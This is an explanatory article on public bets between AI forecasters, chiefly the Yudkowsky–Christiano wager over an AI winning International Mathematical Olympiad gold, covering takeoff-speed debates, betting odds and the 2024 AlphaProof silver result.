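# Public bets between rival AI forecasters: the Olympiad wager, doomsday bets and what their results show

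## Two ways of forecasting AI

In a public bet on AI, two people who disagree about the future of artificial intelligence write down a claim, a date and a stake. The best known recent bet was between Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had worked at OpenAI. They disagreed about how likely an AI was to earn a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for school students, and Yudkowsky won in 2025. Other bets concern lists of AI achievements, economic growth or, in a few cases, whether humans will still exist on a given date.

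Most of these bets are proxies for a larger disagreement that nobody can yet settle directly. Christiano expects AI to transform the world over a period of years, with many visible steps along the way. Yudkowsky expects the world to look fairly normal until AI changes it quite suddenly. They debated this in chat conversations in autumn 2021, which MIRI published as the *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations*. Much of the debate was about which past events, if any, should guide forecasts about AI.

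### Inside view, outside view and trend

The vocabulary comes from research on more everyday forecasts. In *Beware the 'inside view'*, Daniel Kahneman describes assembling a team in the 1970s to write a school textbook on judgement and decision making for Israel's Ministry of Education. After about a year, the team had an outline and a couple of chapters, and he asked everyone to write down how long a finished draft would take. Their estimates ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's curriculum expert, how similar teams had fared. Fox estimated that about 40 per cent had never finished, and he could think of none that had finished in less than seven years or taken more than ten. A few minutes earlier, his own estimate had been as optimistic as everyone else's. The team finished the book eight years later, and nobody ever used it.

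The team's two-year guess was an inside view, a forecast from a causal model of the particular case, including its outline, chapters and authors. Fox's seven to ten years was an outside view, a forecast from how similar past cases turned out. Those cases, here other teams that had built a curriculum from scratch, are the reference class. Kahneman treats the outside figure as a baseline, which the forecaster then adjusts for whatever is special about the case. He claims only that the outside view gives a rough idea of the answer if the reference class is properly chosen. He says the accuracy of this one forecast was surely a fluke and should not count as evidence for the method.

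Trend extrapolation is forecasting that a measured series will continue at its past rate. The textbook team did something close to this in their heads, though they didn't count chapters per month and project that pace forward. Kahneman calls it a mistake, because the first chapters were easier than the rest and the team's commitment was probably at its peak. He treats the mistake as an example of the inside view. In arguments about AI, people more often treat trend extrapolation as an outside view. In *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021), Daniel Kokotajlo complained that the term had stretched to cover analogy, trend extrapolation, deference and even intuition, and he recommended replacing it with those more specific names.

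Forecasters have little to argue about when the project is ordinary. Yudkowsky's own essay *Planning Fallacy* tells people to ask how long similar projects took and to ignore whatever seems special about this one. Disagreement starts when it is unclear which projects are similar. Kokotajlo quotes someone who held that forecasters have to rely on the outside view because no one has ever seen the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI that can do more or less any mental work a person can). Kokotajlo thought this was exactly backwards, because the outside view would work far better if there were past arrivals to consult.

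### Timelines and takeoff

People often confuse two questions about AGI, timelines and takeoff. Timelines are estimates of when a given level of AI will arrive. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it, and people call it fast (or hard) or gradual (or slow) depending on how abrupt it is.

On the second question, Christiano predicted in his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds* that world output would double over some complete four-year interval before it first doubled within a single year. Output currently doubles about every 25 years, which is growth of just under 3 per cent a year. Doubling in four years requires about 19 per cent a year, so even the "slow" scenario would bring faster growth than any earlier period in history.

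A person can have short timelines and expect a gradual takeoff, or have long timelines and expect an abrupt one. In an early but gradual takeoff, AI systems might be able to do most office work about as well as a competent employee in 2029. Firms adopt them over the next few years, world output doubles between 2030 and 2034, and growth then speeds up until output doubles in less than a year. In a late but abrupt takeoff, AI might still be a useful tool in 2060, in an economy growing at its usual 3 per cent. One laboratory then builds a system that can improve its own design, and within a few weeks the system outdoes every human at everything.

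Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety work, published a model of takeoff speed that extends an earlier framework for predicting when AGI will arrive. Estimates of takeoff speed and arrival date constrain each other somewhat. In 2021, Yudkowsky asked Christiano whether his prediction would change if all hell broke loose in 2025 instead of 2055. Christiano said that if this meant something on the scale of a Dyson sphere (a shell of machinery around the sun), his prediction would have been wrong because assumptions behind it would have failed. A gradual takeoff needs years of rising investment and output first, and a very early arrival leaves little time for them.

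In Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, the blogger Scott Alexander summarised the debate and explained why the speed of takeoff matters. A gradual takeoff gives warning, so researchers can test AIs slightly below human level and governments have time to react, though no single actor controls the outcome. In an abrupt takeoff, researchers must already have a way to make the AI safe, without having refined it by trial and error.

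### What each man expects

Christiano's basic argument is that a worse version of something is easier to build than a good one, and that a somewhat worse version of a world-changing AI would still change the world a great deal, so somebody will build the worse one first. When he and Yudkowsky discussed this again in November 2021, he offered two rules about what typically happens. Giant jumps are surprising when many people are working on a problem and making steady progress, and many people will generally be working on a problem that is worth a lot of money.

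In the first of the published talks, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Christiano used software as his example. He expected crappy coding assistants, then slightly less crappy ones, to speed up programming very significantly before anything drastic happened. Once AI matched human output in a given field, he guessed that it would take about a year to double its impact, whereas in an abrupt takeoff it would take weeks. Later doublings could come faster. Once AI had made the whole field of AI research move twice as fast, the next doubling might take six months and the one after it three. Alexander reports that Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three.

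Replying to the 2018 essay, Yudkowsky said he expected economic growth to stay at about 5 per cent a year until AI killed everyone, partly because he thought weaker AI would have trouble getting into the economy. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day achieves little if approval and deployment take up the rest of the time, and an AI that can build houses still needs permission to build them.

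The other part concerns intelligence itself, and here he relied on the inside view. He argued that chimpanzees have at least 95 per cent of the human brain's machinery but nowhere near 10 per cent of the human effect on the world. He also pointed to the nuclear pile, where the reaction dies out if each neutron produces 0.999 new ones on average but grows without limit if it produces 1.001. An AI that can improve itself might cross a similar line, and its results would then rise far less smoothly than the quality of its design.

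Christiano argued that evolution was never selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so a small change could release a large unused potential. AI companies, by contrast, are aiming for usefulness and will take easy gains as soon as they can. Yudkowsky replied that the chimpanzee case is still evidence that a small change to a brain can open up very many fields at once, and that engineers need not find a series of weaker, profitable systems before they find such a change. Alexander was persuaded that the chimpanzees deserve little weight as evidence. That seems right about the analogy, but it doesn't answer the neutron argument, which Alexander admitted left him somewhat confused.

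### The Wright Flyer

An exchange about the Wright Flyer, the brothers' 1903 aeroplane, shows the difference most clearly. In his reply to the essay, Yudkowsky granted that the brothers had built prototypes, but said that these were not prototypes that flew 80 per cent slower. A week later, in Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky (2021), Christiano said that he expected AI to be like computers, aeroplanes, trains, solar panels or basically anything else, and that Yudkowsky expected it to be like nuclear weapons. Yudkowsky answered that he could as easily have used the Flyer as his example. Christiano replied that somebody had to make the Flyer much better before it was important, that flying became an industry in the process, and that its early unimportance was closely tied to why so few people had been working on it.

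Within a couple of days, Yudkowsky put his side plainly: "They built the Wright Flyer. It flew. Previous stuff didn't fly. It happens." In his view, someone at the time who studied earlier vehicles and the industries using them would have struggled to predict it. People fitted the Flyer into a larger history of travel only afterwards, when they knew the outcome. He thinks of AGI in the same way. Earlier AI products may well exist and make a profit, but he doesn't see AGI as the culmination of their progress.

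Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, restated Christiano's view in reply. She said that things certainly happen for the first time, but at small scale and in poor prototypes, such as the Wright Flyer and GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model. They make a big difference to the world only after a lot of investment, as commercial aircraft did in the decades after Kitty Hawk. She said the Kitty Hawk moment for AI that could transform the world or kill everyone had already happened and, like the original, was not immediately a huge deal.

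She added that Christiano expects smooth progress only in measurements that many people are trying hard to improve, such as the cost of travelling a mile. Almost nobody was competing on height flown before 1903, so a jump in that measurement does not contradict his view.

Yudkowsky and Christiano match the history of flight to the history of AI differently. In Yudkowsky's version, the Wright brothers' 1903 flight at Kitty Hawk corresponds to the arrival of AGI, and all earlier AI corresponds to trains and carriages. In Christiano's, Kitty Hawk corresponds to something like AlexNet, the neural network whose success at recognising images in 2012 set off the present wave of work, and the long improvement of aircraft corresponds to the years since. They agree about what happened in 1903, but the history of flight can't settle which stage of it AI has reached.

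Others in the chat tried to settle the disagreement. Rob Bensinger of MIRI argued that the weakness of a technology's first version depends on its physical properties, so ten thousand examples of steady progress in things like building heights should barely change anyone's opinion about AGI. Yudkowsky made the point more rudely, imagining an observer at the dawn of humanity using the heights at which various species fly to estimate the chance that one would leave the atmosphere. Carl Shulman, a researcher closer to Christiano's side, thought the record was relevant because it covers a vast space of ideas, including computer science, and huge leaps from a single insight are very rare in it. He argued that expecting such a leap just as AI starts to speed up its own development means expecting a "separate, additional miracle". This is a good reason to lower the probability of a leap, but how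 far to lower it depends on how much AGI resembles the things in the record, which is what Bensinger questioned.

### Where the labels slip

Yudkowsky and Christiano both mix inside-view and outside-view forecasting, though Yudkowsky leans toward the inside view and Christiano toward the outside view, with a strong preference for trend lines. Christiano's expectation of steady progress rests on a causal story about investors and crowded fields, and *Takeoff Speeds* mentions an argument that he himself calls an inside view. Yudkowsky often cites historical cases, including Bitcoin, fission, and AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a champion at the board game Go in 2016. Astral Codex Ten criticizes both men for trading analogies in this way, which it calls by an old name, "reference class tennis".

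Each also thought his own view described the ordinary world. Christiano suspected that Yudkowsky saw himself as saying that AI will be like all past technologies, and that takeoff will therefore be hard. In November, Christiano objected to the idea that his own view was a "scheme" while Yudkowsky's was a normal spread of probabilities. Yudkowsky agreed that they both believed their models followed from observing the present day. He even expected trends on measurable benchmarks to hold, at least for the next step. Because both accepted the existing trends, they had trouble finding a short-term claim to bet on, and very nearly failed to.

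### Odds, and why people bet in public

The odds of a bet set how much each side pays if it loses. Suppose Ann bets $10 against Bob's $30 that it will rain tomorrow. The bet's implied probability is her stake divided by the whole pot, 10/(10 + 30), or 25 per cent. If that is the true chance of rain, she breaks even on average. Ann should accept only if she thinks rain is more likely than that, and Bob only if he thinks it is less likely.

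If Ann puts the probability at 40 per cent and Bob puts it at 20 per cent, she expects to profit by 0.4 × $30 − 0.6 × $10 = $6 and he expects to profit by 0.8 × $10 − 0.2 × $30 = $2. Any price between their two probabilities would give both an expected profit. An accepted bet therefore shows which side of the price each person is on, but not how far from it they are unless they also publish their probabilities.

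Christiano wanted a bet mainly to test a claim, not to make money. Yudkowsky kept saying that reality surprises people with views like Christiano's, which Christiano considered nonsense. Christiano argued that anyone who calls a way of reasoning worthless in practice should be able to name a future case where it will fail and bet on it. If they can't, he argued, the charge has no empirical content and they should drop it. He also wanted bets "on the record" so that it would be more obvious in hindsight whether events had vindicated Yudkowsky. A dated claim with a stake attached is much harder to reinterpret afterwards than a general remark about people being surprised.

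Yudkowsky also saw some use in betting. He wondered about letting Christiano or Shulman choose the investments in his $6,000 retirement account, to force himself to keep track of how their style of reasoning performed. He wanted to win credibility while there was still a year or two left to use it. But he worried that going straight to bets was too ambitious, and wanted the two of them to work out exactly where they disagreed first.

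## Why the two sides could hardly find a claim to bet on

To bet on a disagreement, two people need a claim that they understand in the same way, or they will argue about who won. Their probabilities must be far enough apart that both find odds in between attractive. The bet must be settled by a date both expect to live to see, while the winnings are still worth having. They also need a judge, either a person or a published record, that both trust. Ann and Bob's bet on tomorrow's rain meets these requirements easily, but bets about AI usually don't, so the bettors spend most of their effort on the resolution criteria, the written conditions that decide who has won.

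In September 2021, Yudkowsky, Christiano and Cotra spent several days in a chat room looking for a claim to bet on. Christiano made an offer that he thought would make this easy. Yudkowsky could name any quantity or yes-or-no question, Christiano would give his prediction, and Yudkowsky could bet against it, or Yudkowsky could predict first. When Yudkowsky didn't pick a topic, Christiano suggested several, including the economic value of language models in two, five and ten years, their scores on benchmarks (standard tests for AI systems), robotics, wages in various industries and the price of computing power. He expected to beat Yudkowsky on practically all of them, but the offer didn't lead to a bet.

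### The same trend line

Christiano readily admitted that he would extrapolate the trend on any topic. Yudkowsky would usually have done the same. He said that if asked whether computer chips would stay on trend for another three years, he would predict yes, because he had no special knowledge of the subject. He didn't see why following a trend should count in favour of Christiano's view, since any superforecaster (someone with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments) could do it.

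Yudkowsky then predicted that the time between an AI first managing a narrow task and outdoing the best humans at it would keep shrinking, as it had from chess to Go. Christiano was keen and asked for a field. They considered programming and a set of competition maths problems, and Christiano suggested measuring how long AI took to get from a weak human's level to a strong one's. That had taken decades in chess and Go, but Christiano, like Yudkowsky, expected it to take only years in the new fields. Yudkowsky worried that if somebody collected the past times, he would say they were shrinking as he had predicted, and Christiano would simply predict that they would go on shrinking.

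They couldn't find a bet in the stock market either. Christiano had invested heavily in AI companies and thought their continued rise should surprise someone with Yudkowsky's views. Yudkowsky replied that a colleague with views like his own had invested in AI companies too.

Cotra's answer was to bet on many trends at once. AI systems tend to improve fairly predictably as their makers build them larger, so for many benchmarks one can plot performance against size and extend the line. She proposed choosing a set of benchmarks and betting on whether more than a certain number of them would jump above their trend lines within two or three years. With 20 benchmarks, Yudkowsky might bet that more than four would. He wouldn't have to say which ones, which mattered to him because in 2015 he could not have predicted that Go in particular was about to jump ahead of its trend.

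Yudkowsky had asked for something similar. He wanted to buy insurance against a whole portfolio of trends breaking upward, if Christiano would sell it cheaply enough. But he was nervous about how Christiano would define a break and what probabilities they would each end up with. He imagined pointing to the shrinking times and Christiano gladly betting that the trend would continue. He would then protest that the trend was his, and they would "fail to bet". Cotra answered that her proposal was about whether a model ten times larger would perform as well as the existing line predicted, not about those times.

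His other, more substantial objection was that he expected benchmark trends to hold for the next step partly because people optimise for benchmarks. Under Goodhart's law, a measure tends to stop tracking what people care about once they aim at it, so he expected scores to stay on trend while becoming a worse guide to the ability they were supposed to measure. Human judges would be harder to fool, but their impressions would also be harder to bet on. He and Christiano therefore agreed about most of the things they could easily measure, which left much of their disagreement without a clear test.

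Yudkowsky suggested that they would have an easier time finding a bet if neither could look at the graphs. Somebody would tell them the values for 2010 and 2011, and they would have to guess the rest. This would have tested their general expectations about progress instead of their ability to read a chart, but it required a domain that neither of them knew much about.

The worry about the word "break" seems fixable, since they could have set the trend lines in advance and counted a result as a break if it matched what the line predicted for a model four times larger. Christiano said any way of quantifying how often things break upward would give them a bet. But Yudkowsky said he might not take a portfolio bet even if Christiano offered one. He thought the price would interest other people, who might be surprised at how unpredictable Christiano thought the world was. The price would have been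 interesting, but neither of them proposed one.

### Flat and narrow forecasts

In November, while they were discussing machine translation, Christiano described the difference between them in another way. He expected Yudkowsky to spread his probability more widely over who would make a great translation product and how good it would be. Christiano put most of his own probability close to the trend, and gave a higher probability to Google doing it in a boring way.

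Suppose two forecasters, Flora and Nadia, consider five fields: translation, robotics, chip design, drug discovery and programming. For each field, they estimate the chance that AI will jump several years ahead of trend within the next three years. Flora thinks many strange things could happen but can't tell which will, so her distribution is flat and she gives each jump 15 per cent. Nadia's distribution is narrow, and she gives each jump 3 per cent.

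They can bet on any of the five jumps. If Flora puts up $8 against Nadia's $92, Flora expects to gain 0.15 × $92 − 0.85 × $8 = $7 on average, and Nadia expects to gain 0.97 × $8 − 0.03 × $92 = $5. But Flora also thinks she will lose 85 times out of 100. She can't offer a jump she thinks is more likely, because she doesn't give any single jump more than 15 per cent. Betting that translation won't jump is the same bet from the other side, with Flora at 85 per cent and Nadia at 97. When Flora is confident about something, such as translation programs getting at least slightly better, Nadia is confident about it too.

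Yudkowsky's position was much like Flora's. A commenter asked him for a claim that he thought was much more likely than not and that Christiano's side doubted. He replied that it would be very hard to find anything in the next five years that he put at 75 per cent and Christiano put at 25. He had trouble finding anything he put above 75 per cent unless it was obvious. Another commenter added that someone with this view can give an enormous advance a fair chance without thinking that a moderate one is likely.

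Betting on a basket of five jumps partly solves the problem. If Flora and Nadia treat the jumps as independent, Flora puts the chance of at least one at 1 − 0.85⁵, or about 56 per cent, and Nadia puts it at 1 − 0.97⁵, or about 14 per cent. They could bet at even money and each would expect to win. This makes Cotra's proposal attractive to someone with a flat distribution, who can be fairly sure that something odd will happen without knowing what.

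A basket of benchmarks works less well if the jumps tend to happen together. If one discovery would cause all five jumps and nothing else would cause any, Flora's chance of seeing at least one falls back to 15 per cent. Yudkowsky's view was partly like this. He expected trends across several technologies to break upward occasionally, when somebody found a new algorithm as important as the transformer, the 2017 network design behind modern language models. The basket would then be largely a bet on whether such a discovery came within two or three years, and he may not have thought that more likely than not.

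### Finding a measure and a judge

The most promising candidate was a bet on innovations like the transformer. Christiano said he would be very surprised if, in a few years, a single clever innovation did more good than spending four times as much on computing. Yudkowsky thought he would be extremely likely to win a bet on that and asked whether the transformer would have counted. Christiano looked at the original paper and found gains of about 100 times on English–German translation and about 10 times on English–French. He agreed that this was evidence against his view but didn't expect gains that large to continue. He argued that as a field grows, it becomes harder for a small group to beat everyone else by a large factor.

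He also said that if DeepMind beat Google Brain, then a separate AI lab at Google, by a factor of ten in computing on translation the following year, it would count significantly against his view. Yudkowsky tested this with an invented case in which DeepMind releases a superb translation program in 2023, with a graph showing that it matched the best earlier results using a twelfth of the training computation. But the rival on the graph is a year old, and the new program also includes an unrelated improvement that the rival lacked, so it is unclear whether the result would count as a win.

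Christiano said he would be more surprised by a clean comparison, and that the evidence would almost certainly be messier. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone would publish the figures for expensive models. He had also worried that nobody would spend ten times the cost of a large model to settle their bet. Even so, he felt they were making progress, because they now had some idea of what would count against Christiano's view.

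They had less success agreeing on what counted as a "big" change. Christiano thought that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, could come to understand what was going on mostly by getting larger. Yudkowsky expected this to require at least one large change in design. He offered to say which changes were large, and Christiano named five, including layers that solve optimisation problems internally and a database lookup in place of the model's usual attention mechanism. Yudkowsky called several of them large or potentially large. Christiano concluded that, on this definition, large changes were already happening more than once a year, so their arrival wouldn't distinguish the two views. Yudkowsky replied that it is easy to find a large change to try but much harder to find one that works. This is reasonable, but they then had to agree on how well a change must work, which was the question they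 had started with.

Other candidate bets had similar problems. In a comment thread, Christiano said he would be pretty surprised if romantic chatbots earned more than $1 billion a year before self-driving cars earned $10 billion. Yudkowsky's impression was that the chatbots would reach $1 billion before cars had what he called "AI freedom-of-the-road". Christiano didn't know what that phrase meant, and Yudkowsky worried that existing self-driving technology might find some restricted use worth $10 billion. Yudkowsky also wouldn't have been surprised to learn that chatbots in China had already passed $1 billion, but neither of them had checked.

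Readers who tried to make their own predictions had the same trouble. One predicted that by 2026 a reputable institution would claim that AI had added at least 0.5 per cent to American or world output. Another reader found a 2019 article citing an estimate by the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers that AI had contributed $2 trillion to world output in the previous year. That was more than 2 per cent of world output, so a reputable institution had made such a claim years before the prediction.

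In another exchange, a relevant result came out before the two sides had agreed on terms for a bet. On 3 November, Yudkowsky brought up EfficientZero, a program that learned to play Atari games from about two hours of play. He said the result, if true, seemed to falsify Christiano's view outright. The writer Gwern estimated that the best earlier version of DeepMind's MuZero would have needed about four times as much play to do as well.

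Christiano suspected the gain was larger than that, but he still didn't think it falsified his view. He guessed that results on this benchmark had improved about fourfold in one year and twofold in the next, so he didn't find another fourfold gain mind-blowing. Few people were working on it, and it had almost no economic value. The gain would have surprised him more if DeepMind had put serious effort into the problem in 2020 and failed. He might then have given a new project of similar size a 10 to 20 per cent chance of making big progress.

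This was consistent with what he had said in September about small fields. But he was now estimating after the fact how surprised he would have been, and he recognised that Yudkowsky might not trust such estimates. The two had not written down a threshold for gains on this benchmark, so they had nothing to score the result against, and it changed neither man's view much.

### Dates that come too late

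Yudkowsky could more easily say what would count in Christiano's favour. He named investment of more than $50 billion in a single model as weak evidence, and $10 trillion as much stronger evidence, perhaps 20 times as likely on Christiano's view as on his own. A factory that could build copies of itself, down to the chips and solar panels, would also clearly favour Christiano. But Christiano wasn't claiming that these things would happen soon, so Yudkowsky wouldn't be proved right if they didn't.

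Christiano had the opposite difficulty with a wager on whether economic growth would speed up before the world ended. Yudkowsky couldn't win it until the world ended, when he wouldn't be able to collect. Money also stops being a useful stake if the world is about to change beyond recognition. Christiano said that if they were betting dollars instead of reputation, he would account for how much a dollar was worth in each possible future.

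They then looked for something impressive that one of them expected before the end and the other didn't. Christiano ruled out an AI passing a serious Turing test, in which a capable judge tries hard to tell it from a human, before the world economy had doubled within a four-year period. Yudkowsky didn't expect an AI to pass one before the end either. A computer proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, seemed a better candidate for a while. Christiano put the chance of a proof before sustained fast growth at one in three and guessed that Yudkowsky would say more than 90 per cent.

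Yudkowsky explained that his confidence was mostly about the growth not happening. He put the probability of a proof before the end of the world at about 65 per cent if AI took a relatively long time to arrive and 40 per cent if it took about five years. He also thought it would be very hard to judge whether growth had been "driven by AI". When they returned to the subject on 24 September, Christiano said that such a proof wouldn't surprise him much, and they moved on.

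### Two complaints

Christiano complained that Yudkowsky avoided almost every prediction about the years before the end. Yudkowsky more or less admitted it, saying that he didn't think he knew a lot about them. He is entitled to that position, just as an engineer can be sure that a dam will burst if the water passes a certain height without knowing how much it will rise next week. But Yudkowsky also charges that reality keeps surprising people like Christiano. That charge is about those same years, and Christiano seems right that it fails if the two of them make the same forecasts about them. Christiano added in the comments that if they did agree about the next five years, Yudkowsky shouldn't claim afterwards that those years looked just like he said.

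Yudkowsky offered to list things that AI probably wouldn't be able to do before the final stage, and said it would be a bad sign for him if he was wrong about more than half of them. He conceded that this test would come late.

Yudkowsky complained that Christiano treated every ordinary trend as evidence for a gradual takeoff, when those trends also fitted his own view. He suspected that if Christiano had been forced to guess how often trends break without first looking at the data, the guess would have been too low. After any jump, somebody can find a measure on which the progress looks smooth. Yudkowsky thought people had done this with AlphaGo, and that they would do it after the world ended if anyone survived.

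Christiano is less open to this charge than he might seem, because he kept asking to agree on the measure before the event. He gave a probability for almost anything Yudkowsky asked about, including a one-in-three chance that Tesla would have full self-driving in 2024. But his theory made its strongest predictions about crowded and profitable fields, and AI had hardly any of those in 2021. He said that none of the deep learning labs was close to paying for itself, and that even work on language models was a thousand to ten thousand times smaller than the semiconductor industry. Yudkowsky said it was a shame that Christiano's view couldn't be falsified yet. He also pointed out that if a jump on an unprofitable benchmark is only weak evidence against Christiano, smooth progress on one is only weak evidence for him.

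That objection is fair, so both theories were vague about the near future. Christiano's theory would become testable as AI grew into a large industry, and Yudkowsky's mostly at the very end. Christiano also claimed to be the better forecaster, which could have been tested at once, but on subjects that Yudkowsky had little interest in studying. Yudkowsky said that learning to beat superforecasters in particular fields might win him prestige but wasn't the right use of his effort, and Christiano agreed that this was fair. Christiano also saw that bets on numbers might mostly show who knew more about the numbers.

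As a simpler substitute for betting, Yudkowsky suggested that they each say what they expected from AI over the next three years and have somebody review the predictions afterwards. If one agreed with the other's prediction and it came true, it wouldn't count for either. Christiano thought this would have much of the value of betting. The claim they eventually settled on came from a commenter, who quoted a public forecast for an AI gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad that Yudkowsky thought was too low.

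## The Olympiad bet: terms, odds and settlement

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) usually takes place in July. Each country sends six school students, who work alone with pen and paper on two exams, one on each of two days. Each exam has three problems and lasts four and a half hours. Students must write full proofs, even when a problem asks for a number. Graders score each solution from 0 to 7, for a maximum total of 42, and give partial credit sparingly. A student who finds the right number without proving it gets at most one point, according to *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities*, an article by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress.

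The organisers award medals by rank, with gold going to roughly the top 8 per cent, silver to the next 16 and bronze to the next 24. The score needed for gold therefore falls when the problems are hard. Winning gold required full marks on five problems in seven of the ten years before the 2025 contest, and on four in the other three.

An AI that gets no partial credit can only score in multiples of seven, so four solutions give it 28 points. That wins gold if the cutoff is 28, but if the cutoff is 29 the AI needs a fifth solution.

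The problems come from algebra, geometry, number theory and combinatorics, which deals with counting and arranging things. Problems 1 and 4 are usually the easiest for students, and 3 and 6 the hardest, but the order can be different for a program. A program can turn many geometry problems into equations and solve them by calculation, while a combinatorics problem often needs an idea specific to that problem.

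The IMO Grand Challenge is a public challenge to build an AI that wins a gold medal under the students' time limits. It gives no partial credit and requires the developers to release the AI openly before the first day of the contest. A company could therefore build a winning AI and still fail the challenge by keeping it private.

### How the odds moved

In November 2021, a commenter on the published debate between Yudkowsky and Christiano pointed out that Metaculus, a forecasting website, gave about an 8 per cent chance that someone would meet the challenge by 2025, with a median date of 2039. Yudkowsky said his own probability was at least 16 per cent, but that he would have to look into it before saying how much higher. When he noticed the rule about open release, he changed his claim to a probability of more than 16 per cent that the technical capability would exist by the end of 2025,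 whether or not anybody released the AI. He was comparing his forecast with the one on Metaculus and did not predict that Christiano would disagree.

Christiano didn't care about open release either. He initially put the chance of a gold medal at 4 per cent, based on his memories of the 2008 contest. He wouldn't have been surprised to see an AI solve 20 to 40 per cent of the problems after modest progress and a fairly serious effort, but he thought gold was much less likely because the problems get harder very quickly.

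He then went through the ten contests from 2011 to 2020 and imagined a very impressive theorem-proving program attempting each one. He found he had badly underestimated how often four solutions were enough for gold, as they were in 2011, 2012, 2015 and 2017. He could imagine the program winning gold in 2011 and 2015. He thought 2012, 2017, 2018 and 2019 would be tough but possible, and that it would probably fail in 2013, 2014, 2016 and 2020. In 2020, for example, it would have needed five solutions and probably couldn't have solved either problem 3 or problem 6.

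The program would also get several tries. If two contests in ten are as favourable as 2011 and 2015, the chance of at least one such contest in the next four is 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 59 per cent. Christiano still thought that a program would have to be surprisingly good to win even in a favourable year, and that someone would have to make a serious and mostly successful effort to build it. He raised his probability of a gold medal to 8 per cent, matching the Metaculus figure Yudkowsky had found too low.

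Christiano later described his first estimate as a classic case of overestimating how hard tasks in one's own field are. Yudkowsky had also picked this question because the forecast looked wrong to him, which made it more likely that Christiano was mistaken. Christiano changed his number within a week without seeing any new progress in AI, so he didn't think the change was much evidence about AI forecasting. But he thought a desire for consistency had kept his final figure too low.

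### The hardest problem

Christiano kept his 4 per cent estimate for a narrower claim, that an AI would solve the hardest problem at one of the contests from 2022 to 2025. He wanted to fix which problem counted as the hardest before anyone saw it. It would be problem 3 if problem 6 was geometry, or if problem 3 was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra. Otherwise it would be problem 6. This rule was a rough way of picking an unusual problem that can't be solved by a standard method, the kind he was most confident AI would struggle with.

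Several readers thought the rule was a poor one. One commenter pointed out that a program with the right tool can prove problem 3 of the 2005 contest in one line. He would have put a higher probability on the hardest problem than on gold. Christiano agreed that some inequalities in three variables are hard for people and easy for machines. He thought there might be a 10 per cent chance of one turning up as the hardest problem over four contests, and a 50 per cent chance that a serious effort would then solve it. Together these give 5 per cent, already more than his 4 per cent.

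Another commenter, who had won a silver medal in 2016 and served on the jury of a harder contest, made the opposite criticism. He thought winning gold was much easier for a machine than solving the hardest problem. In 2015, he said, an AI built for particular types of problem might have scored 35 while being nowhere near able to solve the last problem, which was in combinatorics. Christiano partly agreed but didn't change either number. He accepted that he should lose some credit if an AI solved a "hardest problem" that turned out to be mechanical, though he would regard this as a technicality.

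### The terms of February 2022

Christiano set out the bet in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, a post from February 2022. OpenAI had just announced a theorem prover that had solved some competition problems, including two from past Olympiads, and he wanted to clarify the predictions before there was more news. The bet was on whether, in any year from 2022 to 2025, an AI made before the contest would be able to win gold under the time limits of the Grand Challenge. Christiano put his own probability below 8 per cent and Yudkowsky's above 16 per cent.

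Silver and bronze didn't count. Christiano guessed there was a 20 per cent chance that an AI would win one of those and said that wouldn't change his mind about anything.

The two men bet epistemic credit, a measure of how much more weight one man's forecasts deserve relative to the other's, rather than money. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would get one bit of credit. If not, Christiano would get about an eighth of a bit. Christiano invited Yudkowsky to name a probability above 16 per cent, which would have earned Yudkowsky more credit if an AI won. Christiano emailed him, got no revision, and treated the prediction as exactly 16 per cent.

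Others did bet money on the same event. *I bet USD500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* describes an even-odds bet made with Michael Vassar in early 2023. One commenter on it gave an AI that had not trained on earlier contest questions a 30 to 35 per cent chance of succeeding.

Christiano was uneasy about the sides they had ended up on and would have preferred odds closer to even, with Yudkowsky holding the more unusual opinion. One commenter thought most people working in deep learning would agree with Yudkowsky and put the chance well above 16 per cent, and another's own estimate was 30 per cent. Christiano guessed that most academics in AI would be on his side.

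A reader of the post also set up a market, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, on Manifold, a site where people trade on predictions with play money. The price of a "yes" share is the crowd's estimate of the probability. The market would resolve to yes if either Yudkowsky or Christiano acknowledged that an AI had succeeded. Soon after it opened, one trader bet the price down from 58 per cent to 40 and called it a steal.

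### Silver in 2024

In July 2024, Google DeepMind announced that its AI systems had solved four of that year's six Olympiad problems. AlphaProof, which combines a language model with the learning method behind DeepMind's chess and Go programs, solved problems 1, 2 and 6. It writes its proofs in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check each step. AlphaGeometry 2, a geometry system, solved problem 4. Together they scored 28 points, one short of the 29 needed for gold.

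DeepMind's result would not have counted even with one more point, because its systems took up to three days on some problems, while students have four and a half hours for three. People had also translated the problems into formal language by hand, but Christiano was willing to allow that. Some commenters dismissed the extra time because the developers could presumably have run more computers at once, but DeepMind hadn't done so.

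People also argued about whether AlphaProof had received too much help. Three of the problems asked for an answer as well as a proof, and one commenter claimed that humans had supplied the answers. The mathematician Timothy Gowers, who had judged the solutions for DeepMind, said the system had found the answers itself.

The silver medal fitted Christiano's expectations fairly well. He had thought an AI might solve problems 1 and 4, geometry and certain kinds of equation, and he estimated that this would be enough for gold in 10 to 20 per cent of years. But he said that public progress in AI mathematics since 2021 had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected. The Manifold price was 69 per cent after the announcement and reached about 85 per cent in early 2025.

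### Before the contest, or by the end of the year

The bet's terms still had a gap. Christiano was predicting how an AI built before a contest would perform at it, while Yudkowsky had talked about a capability existing by the end of 2025 and had suggested testing it on past problems that the AI had not seen in training.

Suppose a company finished a new model in November 2025, and it solved five of the July problems under the students' time limits. This wouldn't count under Christiano's wording, because the model didn't exist in July, but it might under Yudkowsky's. The model could also have learned the answers in training, since people post solutions online almost as soon as the students finish. The company could say it had filtered them out of the training data, but outsiders would have trouble checking.

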